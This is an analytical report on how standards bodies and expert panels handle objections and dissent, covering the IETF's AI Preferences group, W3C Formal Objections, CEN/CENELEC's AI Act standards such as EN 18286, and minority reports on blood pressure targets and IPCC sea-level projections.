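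A national body has eight weeks to appeal against a decision. An appeal can go from a subcommittee to its parent committee, then to the technical management board and finally to the council board. The appellant must argue that the committee broke the rules or acted against the interests of trade or the public, for example on safety or health. An appeal about a draft must also involve a question of principle or a threat to the organisations' reputation. Work on the standard continues during the appeal, up to and including the final vote.

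### Rough consensus at the IETF

The IETF has no formal membership, and anyone can join a working group's mailing list, so there is no clear way to decide who could vote. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) argues that voting would also be the wrong method. The document is non-binding guidance, but it is the fullest account of what the IETF means by an answered objection.

A chair who asks "Is everyone OK with choice A?" will hear from everybody who would have preferred something else. Resnick suggests asking whether anyone cannot live with A, and then why. After examining the reasons, the group may change the design, persuade the objector that the flaw is tolerable, or agree that the flaw is real but not worth fixing. In the last case, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objector remains unhappy, as long as the group has truly weighed the objection. The objector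 should then get a reasoned explanation.

Resnick does not consider an objection answered when the objector gives up from exhaustion. He also rejects deals in which two people each agree to drop their objection to the other's proposal, because this leaves two unsolved problems in place of one. A chair may ask the room to hum for or against a proposal, but only to find out where to start the discussion.

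Suppose a hundred participants say a protocol is ready and five say it will congest the network because it has no way to slow down. If nobody replies to the five, there is no consensus, however many others support the draft. But a hundred objectors don't necessarily prevent consensus. In Resnick's other example, a handful of experts settle on a well-tested algorithm after considering one member's alternative. The member then gets a hundred people to write in for the alternative, most of them colleagues who have never taken part. The chair asks each one for further information and gets no reply. Consensus stands because the objection already has an answer and the newcomers have added nothing.

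That second example is too easy because the newcomers come from sales and marketing and have nothing to contribute. In AI work, they may well be publishers, artists or disabled users whom the standard will affect but who have never attended an IETF meeting. They may know something important but phrase it badly, so a chair who asks for informed technical replies could wrongly conclude that they have nothing to contribute.

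Much therefore depends on the chair, whose decisions can be appealed. *Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996) lets anyone complain that a working group did not adequately consider their views, or that it made a technical choice bad enough to put its work in serious jeopardy. The complaint goes first to the chair, then to the area director, who supervises several groups, then to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves standards, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB). The IAB makes the final decision on technical merit and on whether people followed the procedure. Anyone who thinks the procedure itself is unfair can appeal to the trustees of the Internet Society. Appellants have two months to begin, but Bradner deliberately set no deadline for replies, to leave room for agreement.

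The IESG has since tightened its requirements for appeals. An appeal must name the decision being appealed, the grounds and the remedy sought (IESG, 2025). If it contains legal claims, the IESG refuses the whole submission and refers the appellant to the IETF's legal office. The IESG must publish its reasons for refusing an appeal, and the appellant has at least 14 days to send a corrected version.

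### The AI Preferences group

In January 2025 the IETF set up a working group to create a machine-readable way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content. As of June, the group expected to finish by September. In September the chairs issued a "last call", the final request for objections before a draft moves on, and several participants attacked the basis of the draft.

The objectors' main point, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), was that AI is "a technique, not a purpose". Forbidding the use of AI on an article is something like forbidding the use of a particular programming language. Search engines use AI throughout, so such a ban might also remove the article from search results. The group accepted the argument. After a meeting in Zürich, its editors proposed categories based on what the software does with the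 content: training a foundation model, producing AI output for a user, and showing search results that contain only links and verbatim excerpts.

The objectors succeeded at the last formal opportunity. The IETF had not anticipated this, although part of the disagreement was already visible. Open Future, a participating organisation, recorded a dispute over whether the vocabulary should have a broad category for AI use at all in its August update, *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025). The group moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026, according to its history in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*.

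The new categories drew objections too. At a March 2026 meeting, co-chair Mark Nottingham reported criticism of "ai-output" and a worry that publishers who opt out of AI training will vanish from search results (IETF meeting minutes, 2026). The group had removed many of the contentious terms from the vocabulary. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that in April it also agreed to remove the draft's definitions of "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" because the other terms did not need them. The draft that Keller and Thomson (2026) edited later that month still carried a notice that its contents did not reflect consensus.

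A group can end an argument over a disputed term by removing the term, without settling whether the objection to it was right. Resnick's test is whether the group has answered each objection to the draft, so nobody has to justify what the draft no longer contains. A publisher who wanted a standard way to refuse AI summaries could lose it this way, and no chair would have to explain why the objection to that term was right.

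### The W3C's Formal Objection and its Council

At the W3C, a participant who can't accept a decision may file a Formal Objection in writing, and the consortium must rule on it before the work can proceed. The objector should give technical reasons and propose changes that would resolve the objection. W3C staff then have 90 days to investigate and mediate.

If mediation fails, the objection goes to a Council. Its members come from the W3C Team, the Advisory Board, which guides the consortium's management, and the Technical Architecture Group, which looks after the design of the web as a whole. Until 2023, objections went to the Director, the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee, and the W3C had to find a replacement that members would trust as much. The Advisory Board proposed the Council and ran a trial, which the W3C then reviewed.

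People with a stake in the dispute can sit on a Council. The W3C (2023) reports that most of the definitions of an interested party it considered seemed both too narrow and too broad. It also feared that automatic exclusion would tempt people to share their views privately to keep their seats. These are reasonable arguments for a small community in which most experts work for somebody affected. But an objector may face a Council member who has already argued for the other side, although the other potential members can vote to dismiss that person.

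A Council tries to reach consensus and can vote if it fails. If all its potential members agree with the Team's recommendation, they can adopt it without convening. The Council must publish a report that upholds or overrules the objection and gives its reasons, and it should address each of the objector's arguments. The report must also name the people who took part in the decision and include any minority opinion they wrote. The other two bodies don't require a record of disagreement over how an objection was decided. The W3C's index of reports includes an upheld objection to retiring a specification that lets web pages make a phone vibrate. The W3C overruled another objection, about references to an ISO/IEC document in a specification for digital identity credentials.

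### Encrypted Media Extensions

The best-known objection in the W3C's history, to Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), came before the Council existed. EME is an interface that lets web pages play copy-protected films through the browser's decryption software. Netflix and other streaming services wanted it so that viewers would not need plug-ins. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, filed a Formal Objection in May 2013, when the work was starting, and joined the W3C to pursue it.

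Part of the EFF's argument was a forecast that users would be less safe. American law forbids breaking a digital lock even for a lawful purpose, so companies could threaten security researchers who found flaws in the decryption software. The EFF proposed that W3C members promise to use that law only against people who had also broken another law, such as copyright, but members did not agree on this compromise. Berners-Lee argued that film companies would insist on copy protection whatever the W3C did, and that a standard interface inside the browser would protect users better than the alternatives.

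In July 2017 Berners-Lee overruled the remaining objections. The EFF appealed, and enough members supported the appeal to force a vote of the whole membership. In September the W3C announced that 108 members had voted for publication and 57 against, with 20 abstentions. It published EME as a standard on 18 September, and the EFF resigned the same day in an open letter by the writer Cory Doctorow. According to Doctorow, many members' representatives had said privately that they thought EME was a terrible idea and wished their employers were not on the other side. If so, the vote missed a good deal of disagreement within the member organisations.

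The same vote would have failed at ISO. Excluding abstentions, 65.5% voted in favour and 34.5% against, just short of ISO's two-thirds threshold and well over its limit of a quarter against. The comparison is loose, since ISO counts votes by country and the W3C by organisation. ISO's rules might also have worked against the EFF, because ISO could have excluded negative votes that offered only a demand for a promise not to sue, which is hardly a comment "of a technical nature".

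People outside the W3C could read the complete record of the objection, the replies and the result, and they still can. But no one at the W3C had to check later whether the forecast that researchers would be deterred was correct.

### What an outsider can read afterwards

| | Who objected | Why | How the body answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and the IEC | National bodies receive the ballot results; the public does not | National bodies receive the text of all comments | National bodies receive the secretariat's observation on each comment |
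| IETF | Named individuals, in public email archives | The objector's own emails | Replies on the same list, and published decisions on appeals to the IESG and IAB |
| W3C | Published objections, sometimes with members' names removed | The text of the objection, even if the objector withdrew it | A Council report with reasons, sometimes with a members-only supplement |

ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for how organisations should manage their AI systems, is an example of the top row. Companies can be certified against it. Buyers of the standard get the text and the committee's name, but not which countries voted against it or how the committee answered them. If one of those countries had warned that certification would check paperwork and miss dangerous systems, an outsider would have no official way to find out.

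ISO and IEC deliberately keep their discussions secret. They bar journalists from meetings, forbid participants to comment publicly on positions that others took there, and require the secretary to destroy any recording or transcript once the minutes are approved. Delegates may well speak more freely as a result, and a national body can change its position without embarrassment. But ISO and IEC don't treat minority views as unpublishable in principle. When they set up a group to judge whether a new field needs standards, its report to their management boards must include minority views.

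At the IETF, anyone can find the message that the BBC's Needham (2025) sent on the closing day of the AI Preferences last call, but checking whether anyone answered a particular point can mean reading hundreds of emails. The shorter records leave out detail. The March 2026 minutes record that "some felt" there was an imbalance of power, without naming them. The group also posts AI-generated summaries, with a warning that they may be inaccurate, and the IETF's *Session Summary* (2026) of that meeting wrongly places it at IETF 119 instead of IETF 125.

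The IETF also keeps some of its reasoning private. Bradner's rules require a public record of standards work, but the IESG does not have to publish its deliberations on an appeal. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein complained to the IAB about this secrecy in October 2025, and the IAB (2025) published its response in December. An IETF draft to replace Bradner's rules adds a sentence saying that not all of these discussions need to be public. The draft was still in working group last call in July 2026.

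Of the three bodies, the W3C makes it easiest for an outsider to follow a single objection. Its guidance requires staff to publish every Formal Objection to a public document by the time the Council starts work, including those the objector has withdrawn or is expected to withdraw. This makes it harder to file an objection as a bargaining chip and then quietly drop it. Names may still be withheld. In one objection to the consortium's statement of privacy principles, which Le Hégaret (2025) forwarded to a public list with the Council's decision, the objector endorses the comments of "[Member A]". If a member adds arguments in confidence, the W3C has a template for answering them in a separate report that only members can read.

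### Whether one firm can stall a standard

Any rule that makes a group stop and answer an objection can be used to slow the group down. A company that sells a rival product, or that would have to change its own, gains from delay. The W3C looks most exposed to this tactic, because work waits for the decision on an objection. Its Council overruled the objection to the privacy principles in May 2025, eight months after staff posted it. The objector had also complained that the document would harm competition, and it is hard to tell from the text whether that concern was public-spirited or commercial.

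For at least twenty years, people have argued that some participants use appeals to stall progress in the IETF, and that an appeal takes far more work to answer than to write. *Requiring Support for Appealing to the IESG and IAB* (Eggert, 2026) repeats this argument and revives a proposal from nineteen years earlier. An appellant would need three active IETF participants to agree that the matter deserves review, even if they disagree with the appellant. The requirement would not apply to complaints to a chair or an area director.

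One reply is that these rules give an objector less power to delay than the charge implies. ISO and the IEC keep working during an appeal, and an IETF chair can move on once the group has answered the objection. A single firm cannot vote at ISO, and EME went ahead despite 57 opposing votes. Resnick adds that counting heads would help large firms more, because a firm that could send a hundred employees to a mailing list would outvote a single engineer with a sound objection.

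The length of a delay is also poor evidence of bad faith. Objections delayed the AI Preferences group by about a year, but several participants raised them and the group concluded that they were right. How objectors respond to an answer is better evidence. Resnick's chair asks whether they have further information, and someone who only wants delay will tend to repeat the original message. The W3C's rule on reopening decisions also depends on new information.

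Eggert's proposal would mostly affect people who act alone. Supporters would need a recent record of IETF participation, and an appellant who went on from the IESG to the IAB would need new supporters. A long-standing participant could find them in an afternoon, but a newspaper's engineer who joined the AI Preferences list to make one point might know nobody who qualifies, and could send only one message to one public list to look for them. Under the draft, the IESG or the IAB could still choose to hear an appeal without enough supporters.

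## Objections to the European standards for the AI Act

The European standards that support the EU's AI Act are legally voluntary, but a company that follows one gains legal protection. The committee that writes the standards therefore decides part of what the Act means in practice, and anyone who loses an argument there has few other places to raise it.

### JTC 21 and the weight of its standards

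The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or policing, are general. A provider must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and run a quality management system, and the Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies. In May 2023, before the Act had passed, the European Commission asked the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, to start work on the standards. Both are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees from 34 countries. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021.

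When JTC 21 finishes a standard, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a provider who follows this harmonised standard complies with the part of the Act it covers. Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions as European Ombudsman, noted in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that following such a standard can in practice be the only way to show compliance. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

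The AI standards also have to deal with values, because the Commission asked for standards that reduce risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. Anjinho pointed out that this requires the standards bodies to make broader choices about how people should design and use AI. One draft put its procedures for consulting people about fundamental rights in an annex marked "informative", the label for material that sets no requirements. Test results cannot settle an objection that such consultation should be compulsory.

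The committee's makeup is disputed. Euronews (2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% civil society. The European Commission later told the Ombudsman that, in a survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both counts could be roughly right, because some of the independents may be consultants, whom the campaigners grouped with industry, and only 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered the survey.

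### From comment to vote

A working group of experts writes each draft. Other experts comment on it, and the project editor proposes a response to each comment. Anyone unhappy with the response can file a reconsideration request, which the group discusses. In late 2025 the group drafting the risk management standard was working through more than 400 such requests.

The draft then goes to Enquiry, when national bodies comment and vote on it. For the AI standards, this stage lasts twelve weeks. Partner and liaison organisations, including trade unions and consumer groups, may also comment. Anyone in a member country may comment through the national standards body without joining it, so the nurse could too, if they knew the draft existed. Some countries close their consultations early. In a comment on Adam Leon Smith's post about one draft, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a reader asked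 where people outside CEN could find the text.

Normally the committee answers the comments, revises the draft and sends it to a Formal Vote, in which national bodies approve or reject the final text. A national body that objected during the Enquiry can therefore see how the committee dealt with its objection before voting again.

### The October 2025 measures

By autumn 2025 the standards were late. At a joint meeting on 14–16 October, the technical boards that oversee CEN's and CENELEC's work adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, which CEN and CENELEC said was meant to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". The boards also allowed a draft that passed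 its Enquiry to be published without a Formal Vote. The committee would deal with any comments from the Enquiry in the next version, which it would start preparing straight after publication.

On 23 October the leaders of several of the standards projects asked the boards to restore the consensus process, arguing that handing the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation (MLex, *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process*, 2025). In a defence MLex published soon afterwards, the boards said the departure from consensus was "exceptional" and meant to deliver the standards on time. In their fuller statement, they added that it was temporary, that the working groups would still see every draft and that the Enquiry would remain open to all.

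CEN and CENELEC's internal regulations gave the project leaders some support. When the Ombudsman later asked about procedure, the two bodies quoted a rule under which a European standard goes through a public enquiry "followed by a Formal Vote". The regulations may allow exceptions elsewhere, so this isn't conclusive. The leaders' other complaint is harder to answer, because experts who see a draft for information and final comments have less control over it than experts who write it, even if the drafting group includes some of their colleagues.

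Skipping the Formal Vote also limited what a comment could achieve. ISO lets a draft skip its final vote only if it needs no technical changes. The European boards set no such condition, so a draft could pass with serious faults that national bodies had pointed out, and companies would start relying on it before the faults were corrected. This gives a national body a reason to vote against a draft it broadly supports, because its corrections wait for the next version if the draft passes, but the committee has to deal with them now if it fails.

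The boards did have a real problem, because providers of high-risk systems would soon have to obey the Act, and without standards they would have to work out for themselves what it required. The Commission had urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delays. At JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November, Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise and expressed support for the boards' decisions, according to the December issue of the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) runs for a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness. But if too few experts were available, giving the work to a smaller group of those already active would not add any.

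The case for haste also weakened during that meeting, when the Commission proposed on 19 November that the rules for high-risk systems should apply only once standards and other support were available. CEN and CENELEC could not plan around this because it was only a proposal. The EU later amended the Act, and the recitals of the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, mention the delayed preparation of standards.

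In a partial answer to the project leaders, JTC 21's chair worked with them and the heads of the working groups on an implementation plan that took experts' concerns into account, ETUC reported in the November issue of its newsletter. The newsletter did not describe the plan, so outsiders could not tell which concerns it addressed.

### EN 18286, the first standard to reach a vote

EN 18286 sets out the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires providers to have. It covers testing, data management, monitoring after release and the reporting of serious incidents. JTC 21 wrote it because the Commission had found that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI systems, differed fundamentally from the Act in its concept of risk and in the goals of its management system.

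On 14 October 2025, the day the boards began their meeting, the working group agreed unanimously on the draft. The Enquiry ran from 30 October to 22 January 2026. The draft failed on both the number of national members in favour and the vote weighted by population, according to ETUC (2026), and it drew 1,288 comments. The newsletter gave no tally and did not name the countries that voted against, so it is unclear whether the objectors were a majority or a large minority.

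The working group's experts were unanimous but the national vote failed, possibly because the experts had spent a year on the text and settled their differences, while the national bodies consulted companies, regulators and others who were reading it for the first time. Alternatively, some national bodies may have voted no to make sure that JTC 21 answered their comments before publication. The boards had announced the shortcut a week before the Enquiry opened, so the national bodies had time to notice it, but nobody has published evidence that any of them reasoned this way. In either case, outsiders could not infer much from the working group's unanimity about how much opposition the draft would meet.

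The shortcut did not apply to the draft because it had failed. The project editor proposed a response to every comment, and the group met in London from 2 to 6 March to consider requests for reconsideration. The group could not have debated all 1,288 comments, since five eight-hour days would have allowed less than two minutes for each. Most objectors probably received only the editor's written response.

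EN 18286 went to a Formal Vote, which closed on 11 June, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October 2026. A provider that follows the standard is now presumed to comply with the parts of Article 17 it covers.

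This timetable is some evidence against the shortcut. The Formal Vote closed twenty weeks after the Enquiry did, even though the committee had to revise a rejected draft in between. The standard was ready before the boards' deadline. But EN 18286 was the most advanced of the drafts, and those that started later had less time.

The public can see little of what the objections changed. The draft's scope originally covered the definition, implementation, maintenance and "improvement" of a quality management system. The later catalogue entry drops "improvement" and adds that the standard is mainly for organisations that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service. A national body may have asked for this, or the editors may have been making the series consistent, since JTC 21 had adopted almost the same sentence for two other drafts before the Enquiry opened. The responses to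 the comments presumably give the reason, but the public cannot read them.

CEN and CENELEC announced the publication in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, calling it a milestone. They did not mention the failed first vote or the result of the second. The clearest public account of the failure is two sentences in a newsletter that CEN and CENELEC estimated had about 500 subscribers.

### The drafts behind it

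In February 2026 most of the other standards for the Act had not yet reached a vote.

| Subject | Stage in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Draft finished in December and sent to the Commission for checking; revised scope awaiting approval |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Draft sent to the Commission for checking |
| Accuracy and robustness | Draft about to go to the Commission |
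| Bias; quality of datasets | Both under revision, due at the Commission by 15 June |
| System logging (led by ISO and IEC) | In Enquiry until 10 February |

The Commission had decided to check every draft it had requested before it went to Enquiry. When it found that the cybersecurity draft did not meet the conditions for a harmonised standard, the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. Under the October measures, a national body's objection to the same text could wait until after publication. The Commission has a good reason to go first, since a standard it refuses to cite is of little use to providers. But as a result, the institution with the final say gets its objections answered early, while members who lose the vote have to wait.

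To finish the risk management standard sooner, its working group set aside, without a vote, contributions towards a catalogue of risks and planned to return to them in 2026 as a separate project. An expert who thought providers needed the catalogue would have no reason to call this a rejection. But providers could begin using the main standard without it, and nothing obliges the group to give a later catalogue the same legal weight.

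### The complaint about secrecy

Corporate Europe Observatory sent the Commission a list of questions while preparing its report on the committee. The European Commission (2025) replied on 8 January 2025 that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC put into the standards or for how they drafted them. It said its power was to review finished standards and decide whether to endorse them.

In May the group asked for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of the working group that was drafting EN 18286 and the risk management standard. It complained to the Ombudsman in July. In August the Commission's digital department replied that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing whom the experts worked for. The group had the right to ask the Commission to review that answer but did not. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September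 and said the Commission's denial of responsibility seemed hard to reconcile with recent case law. The Court had ruled in 2016 that the Commission must subject the drafting of harmonised standards to "detailed monitoring".

In its reply of February 2026 the Commission accepted that duty and described how it had carried it out. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21, and some attended working group meetings. A few could log in to the online platform where CEN and CENELEC keep the committee's documents. The claim to hold no minutes therefore seems to rest on who keeps the files, since Commission staff could apparently read them. The claim about affiliations has a stronger basis, because the platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, so even an official with a login could not learn from it whether the people resisting a clause worked for the companies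 it would bind.

The campaigners wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which require members to declare conflicts of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude the companies that build AI systems, along with their expertise. That is a fair objection to barring people with conflicts, but requiring them to disclose their employers would not exclude anyone. The Commission also argued that publishing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. Working drafts might well compete with the standards they sell, but publishing how each country voted, or a paragraph on why the committee rejected the main objections, seems unlikely to reduce sales.

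In April 2026 European Ombudsman Anjinho wrote that important transparency issues remained. The Court had ruled that the public must have access to finished harmonised standards, but it had not decided whether the same applied to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. In her decision of 25 November, she found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, had reviewed the substance of the standards and was working to involve civil society more. She also made a series of suggestions encouraging the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency (European Ombudsman, 2026). Two days later her office announced the decision under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Read alone, the headline could suggest that the complaint had succeeded.

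The complaint mostly failed, but it is far better documented than the objections to EN 18286. Anyone can read the complainant's main arguments, the Ombudsman's questions, the Commission's seventeen-page reply and the outcome. If JTC 21's minutes ever become important, for instance in a court case, the argument for making them public will be easy to find.

### The Article 11 objection

The Commission told the Ombudsman that formal objections were another safeguard. Under Article 11 of the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard that it thinks does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it covers. The Commission then decides whether to keep the standard's citation in the Official Journal, keep it with restrictions or withdraw it. If the citation is withdrawn, the standard no longer gives a presumption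 of conformity. EN 18286 has been open to such objections since its citation in October 2026.

Hardly anyone who objects inside JTC 21 can use Article 11. Trade unions, consumer groups, companies, individual experts and the national standards bodies that voted against the draft would all have to persuade a government or the Parliament to act for them. A government may be willing, since it must enforce the Act and would have to deal with a standard that let dangerous systems through. But it needs to know about the objection, and under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in their work.

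The grounds for objection are also narrow, because the objector must show that the standard falls short of the Act. Showing that the committee ignored a good argument, or that a stricter standard would have been wiser, is not enough. An objection based on a forecast could meet this test if the forecast came true. For example, a national body might warn that providers could follow EN 18286 to the letter and still miss serious incidents. If that then happened several times, a government could cite those incidents as evidence that the standard does not deliver what Article 17 requires. An objection based on values would be less likely to succeed, unless the objector could tie it to a right that the Act protects.

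The Commission would also be judging its own earlier decision, because it cites a standard only after finding that the standard meets the Act's requirements. New evidence would make it easier for the Commission to reverse that decision without admitting a mistake. Objections from 2026 would help if someone could show that the objectors had predicted the problem.

An expert who objects to a draft standard may not have to wait for CEN and CENELEC to publish anything. Their copyright policy does not stop contributors from using their own contributions elsewhere, provided this does not harm the use of the common work. The code of conduct forbids experts to reveal who else took part when they use information that is not in the official minutes. So an expert could apparently publish the objection, with its date and reasons, as long as the text does not identify who opposed it or reproduce the confidential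 draft.

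## Minority statements in expert reports

Members of a scientific panel usually have more freedom to dissent than the experts on JTC 21. They can often sign a dissent in the panel's report, publish it elsewhere or resign. But panels can acknowledge a disagreement in ways that hide most of it from readers.

### How a report can show disagreement

Suppose the university had referred the chatbot to an expert panel that included the nurse, who again predicted that the filter would miss more than one in twenty crisis messages.

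The other members might offer to soften the wording. If they write that the filter should catch "most" urgent messages and the nurse accepts the change, readers see a slightly cautious sentence and no sign of disagreement. A footnote that "some members expect a higher error rate" shows that members disagreed, but seldom who or why. The panel could also print the range of members' estimates, for example that the filter would miss between 1% and 10% of crisis messages. Readers could check that range against the log a year later, though they couldn't tell whether one member or half the panel gave the higher estimate.

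A signed minority statement shows who disagreed, how many of them there were, and why. It takes more work, and Dang would reserve it for disagreements that the main text cannot accommodate. Dang's model is the Many Smiles Collaboration, in which 21 laboratories tested whether making a facial expression can change how a person feels. The team deliberately included believers and sceptics, and agreed at the start that dissenters could publish a supplement to the paper. Nobody needed to, because the authors could describe the remaining disagreements in the paper. Without such an arrangement, a scientist who rejects a joint paper's conclusion can do little except take their name off it.

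Members can also resign. In January 2005 the hurricane researcher Chris Landsea left the team preparing the IPCC's fourth assessment after a lead author told journalists that warming was linked to hurricane activity, a claim Landsea thought the science did not support. Resignations attract attention, but those who resign give up their say over the text. If a threat to resign works, the others change the text and outsiders may never hear of the threat.

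### What the rules allow

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine advise the American government through committees of volunteer experts. A committee aims for consensus but need not reach it. It can describe unresolved differences in the body of the report, and a member who still disagrees can write a dissent for the appendix. In a 2002 report on fuel-economy standards, most of the committee concluded that the move to smaller, lighter cars in the 1970s and early 1980s had probably caused between 1,300 and 2,600 extra road deaths in 1993. Two members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, signed an appendix to the report arguing that the link between weight and safety was too uncertain to support that conclusion.

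The European Commission's expert groups have a comparable rule. One of them, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, wrote the EU's ethics guidelines for AI in 2018 and 2019. The group had to adopt its documents by consensus and could vote only if consensus failed, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). Any member could decline to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead. Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, notes that all 52 members signed.

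Greene and Keller disowned one part of a report and remained authors of the rest. The EU right to dissent, by contrast, was an alternative to signing, as Smuha describes it, so a member who objected to two paragraphs had to withhold support from the whole document. That may be part of why nobody used the right.

### Blood pressure after sixty

The best-known recent dissent on a medical panel concerned the target for systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two figures in a reading. American doctors had for years tried to bring it below 140 in almost all their patients, the target that the seventh Joint National Committee had set in 2003. In December 2013 the members of its successor, JNC 8, raised the target to 150 for people aged 60 or over who had neither diabetes nor kidney disease.

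Five of the panel's 17 members disagreed, according to *Relationship of Blood Pressure With Mortality and Cardiovascular Events Among Hypertensive Patients*. The panel acknowledged in its main report that it had not been unanimous. In January 2014 the five published a signed paper, subtitled "the minority view", in another journal. Its first author was Jackson Wright, a kidney and hypertension specialist.

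Both sides had read the same trials, and those that compared the two targets most directly were inconclusive. *Blood Pressure J-Curve* summarises two from Japan. In JATOS, researchers assigned 4,418 people aged 65 to 85 to a target either below 140 or between 140 and 160, and found no significant difference in heart, brain and kidney disease after two years. In VALISH, with 3,260 patients, the rate of cardiovascular events was 11% lower with the stricter target (10.6 per 1,000 patient-years, compared with 12.0), but the trial was too small to distinguish such a difference from chance.

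The majority concluded that a target below 140 "provides no additional benefit", but the minority thought the evidence too thin to justify changing a target that doctors already used. They disagreed more about the burden of proof than about the data. The majority wanted trial evidence before asking patients to take more drugs, while the minority wanted it before telling doctors to ease off.

The minority also warned that treating older people less intensively might undo some of the long decline in deaths from heart disease and stroke. The *South African hypertension practice guideline 2014* rejected the new target for much the same reasons. But the new target also had large potential benefits. *Cardiovascular guidelines*, a commentary on the change, estimated that 13 million treated Americans might take fewer pills, and it cited a study linking blood pressure drugs to a 30% to 40% higher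 risk of injurious falls in older people.

A relevant trial, SPRINT, had begun recruiting in 2010 with funding from the US National Institutes of Health. Its researchers enrolled 9,361 people aged 50 or over with raised cardiovascular risk, excluding those with diabetes or a past stroke, and randomly assigned them to a systolic target below 120 or below 140. In 2015 the institutes stopped the trial early because patients assigned to the lower target were doing better.

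After a median of about three and a quarter years, 5.2% of the group with the lower target had suffered a heart attack, stroke, heart failure or a related event, or had died of cardiovascular disease, compared with 6.8% of the other group. The rate of these events over time was 25% lower, and deaths from any cause were 27% lower. Among the 2,636 participants aged 75 or over, the benefit was at least as large, with a 34% reduction in cardiovascular events. Patients with the lower target fainted or had acute kidney injury more often, but did not have more injurious falls.

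The two Japanese trials had tested whether a target of 140 was better than 150. SPRINT tested whether 120 was better than 140, so none of its participants had the relaxed target that the minority opposed. If pushing pressure well below 140 saves lives, letting it rise to 150 is probably unwise, but that is an inference. The Chinese STEP trial, published in 2021, was a closer test. It compared a target of 110 to 130 with one of 130 to 150 in 8,511 patients aged 60 to 80, and the stricter target reduced cardiovascular events by 26%. The minority's view has held up well, though this evidence suggests that even its preferred target was too lax.

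In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association set a systolic blood pressure target below 130 mm Hg for most older adults. The European societies chose a target below 140 the following year, as the comparison in *Fimasartan reduces clinic and home pulse pressure in elderly hypertensive patients* shows. The American associations of internists and family doctors had also looked at the SPRINT trial, but in January 2017 they kept 150 as the general target for people over 60. Even a trial as large as SPRINT left room to disagree about how much treatment is worth its side effects.

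The minority paper probably did little to bring about the 2017 change. SPRINT would have reported in any case, and the new guideline came from other organisations, since the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had stopped issuing such guidelines before JNC 8 finished. Wright was also one of SPRINT's leaders, so the dissent and the trial were connected partly because he worked on both. The paper's more immediate effect was to let doctors learn, in the nearly two years before SPRINT reported, that almost a third of the panel would have kept treating a 65-year-old patient with a systolic pressure of 145, and why.

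### Ice sheets in the 2007 climate report

Dang describes a disagreement in the IPCC's fourth assessment over how much polar ice would add to sea level. It affected which processes the authors left out of their estimate, but no one on the assessment signed a minority statement about sea level.

The IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, published in 2007, projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres between the late twentieth century and the 2090s, depending mainly on emissions. The range excluded any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica. Satellites had recently shown some glaciers speeding up, but the models of the time could not reproduce this. The summary for policymakers noted the omission and added that the top of the range would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if ice flow increased in step with temperature. It said that larger values were possible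 but gave no upper limit.

The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues criticised the IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise in "The Limits of Consensus", published in *Science* that year. They argued that consensus had been useful while governments still doubted that people were warming the planet, but that by 2007 governments also needed to know how bad things could get. A search for agreement tends to exclude extreme outcomes because experts agree on them least. IPCC scientists had become less certain, yet the published range looked narrower and lower than the previous report's 9 to 88 centimetres, and readers were likely to remember the numbers and forget the note qualifying them. Oppenheimer and his colleagues wanted the IPCC to use other evidence, including expert judgment, where models failed, and to publish an account of its members' differing views.

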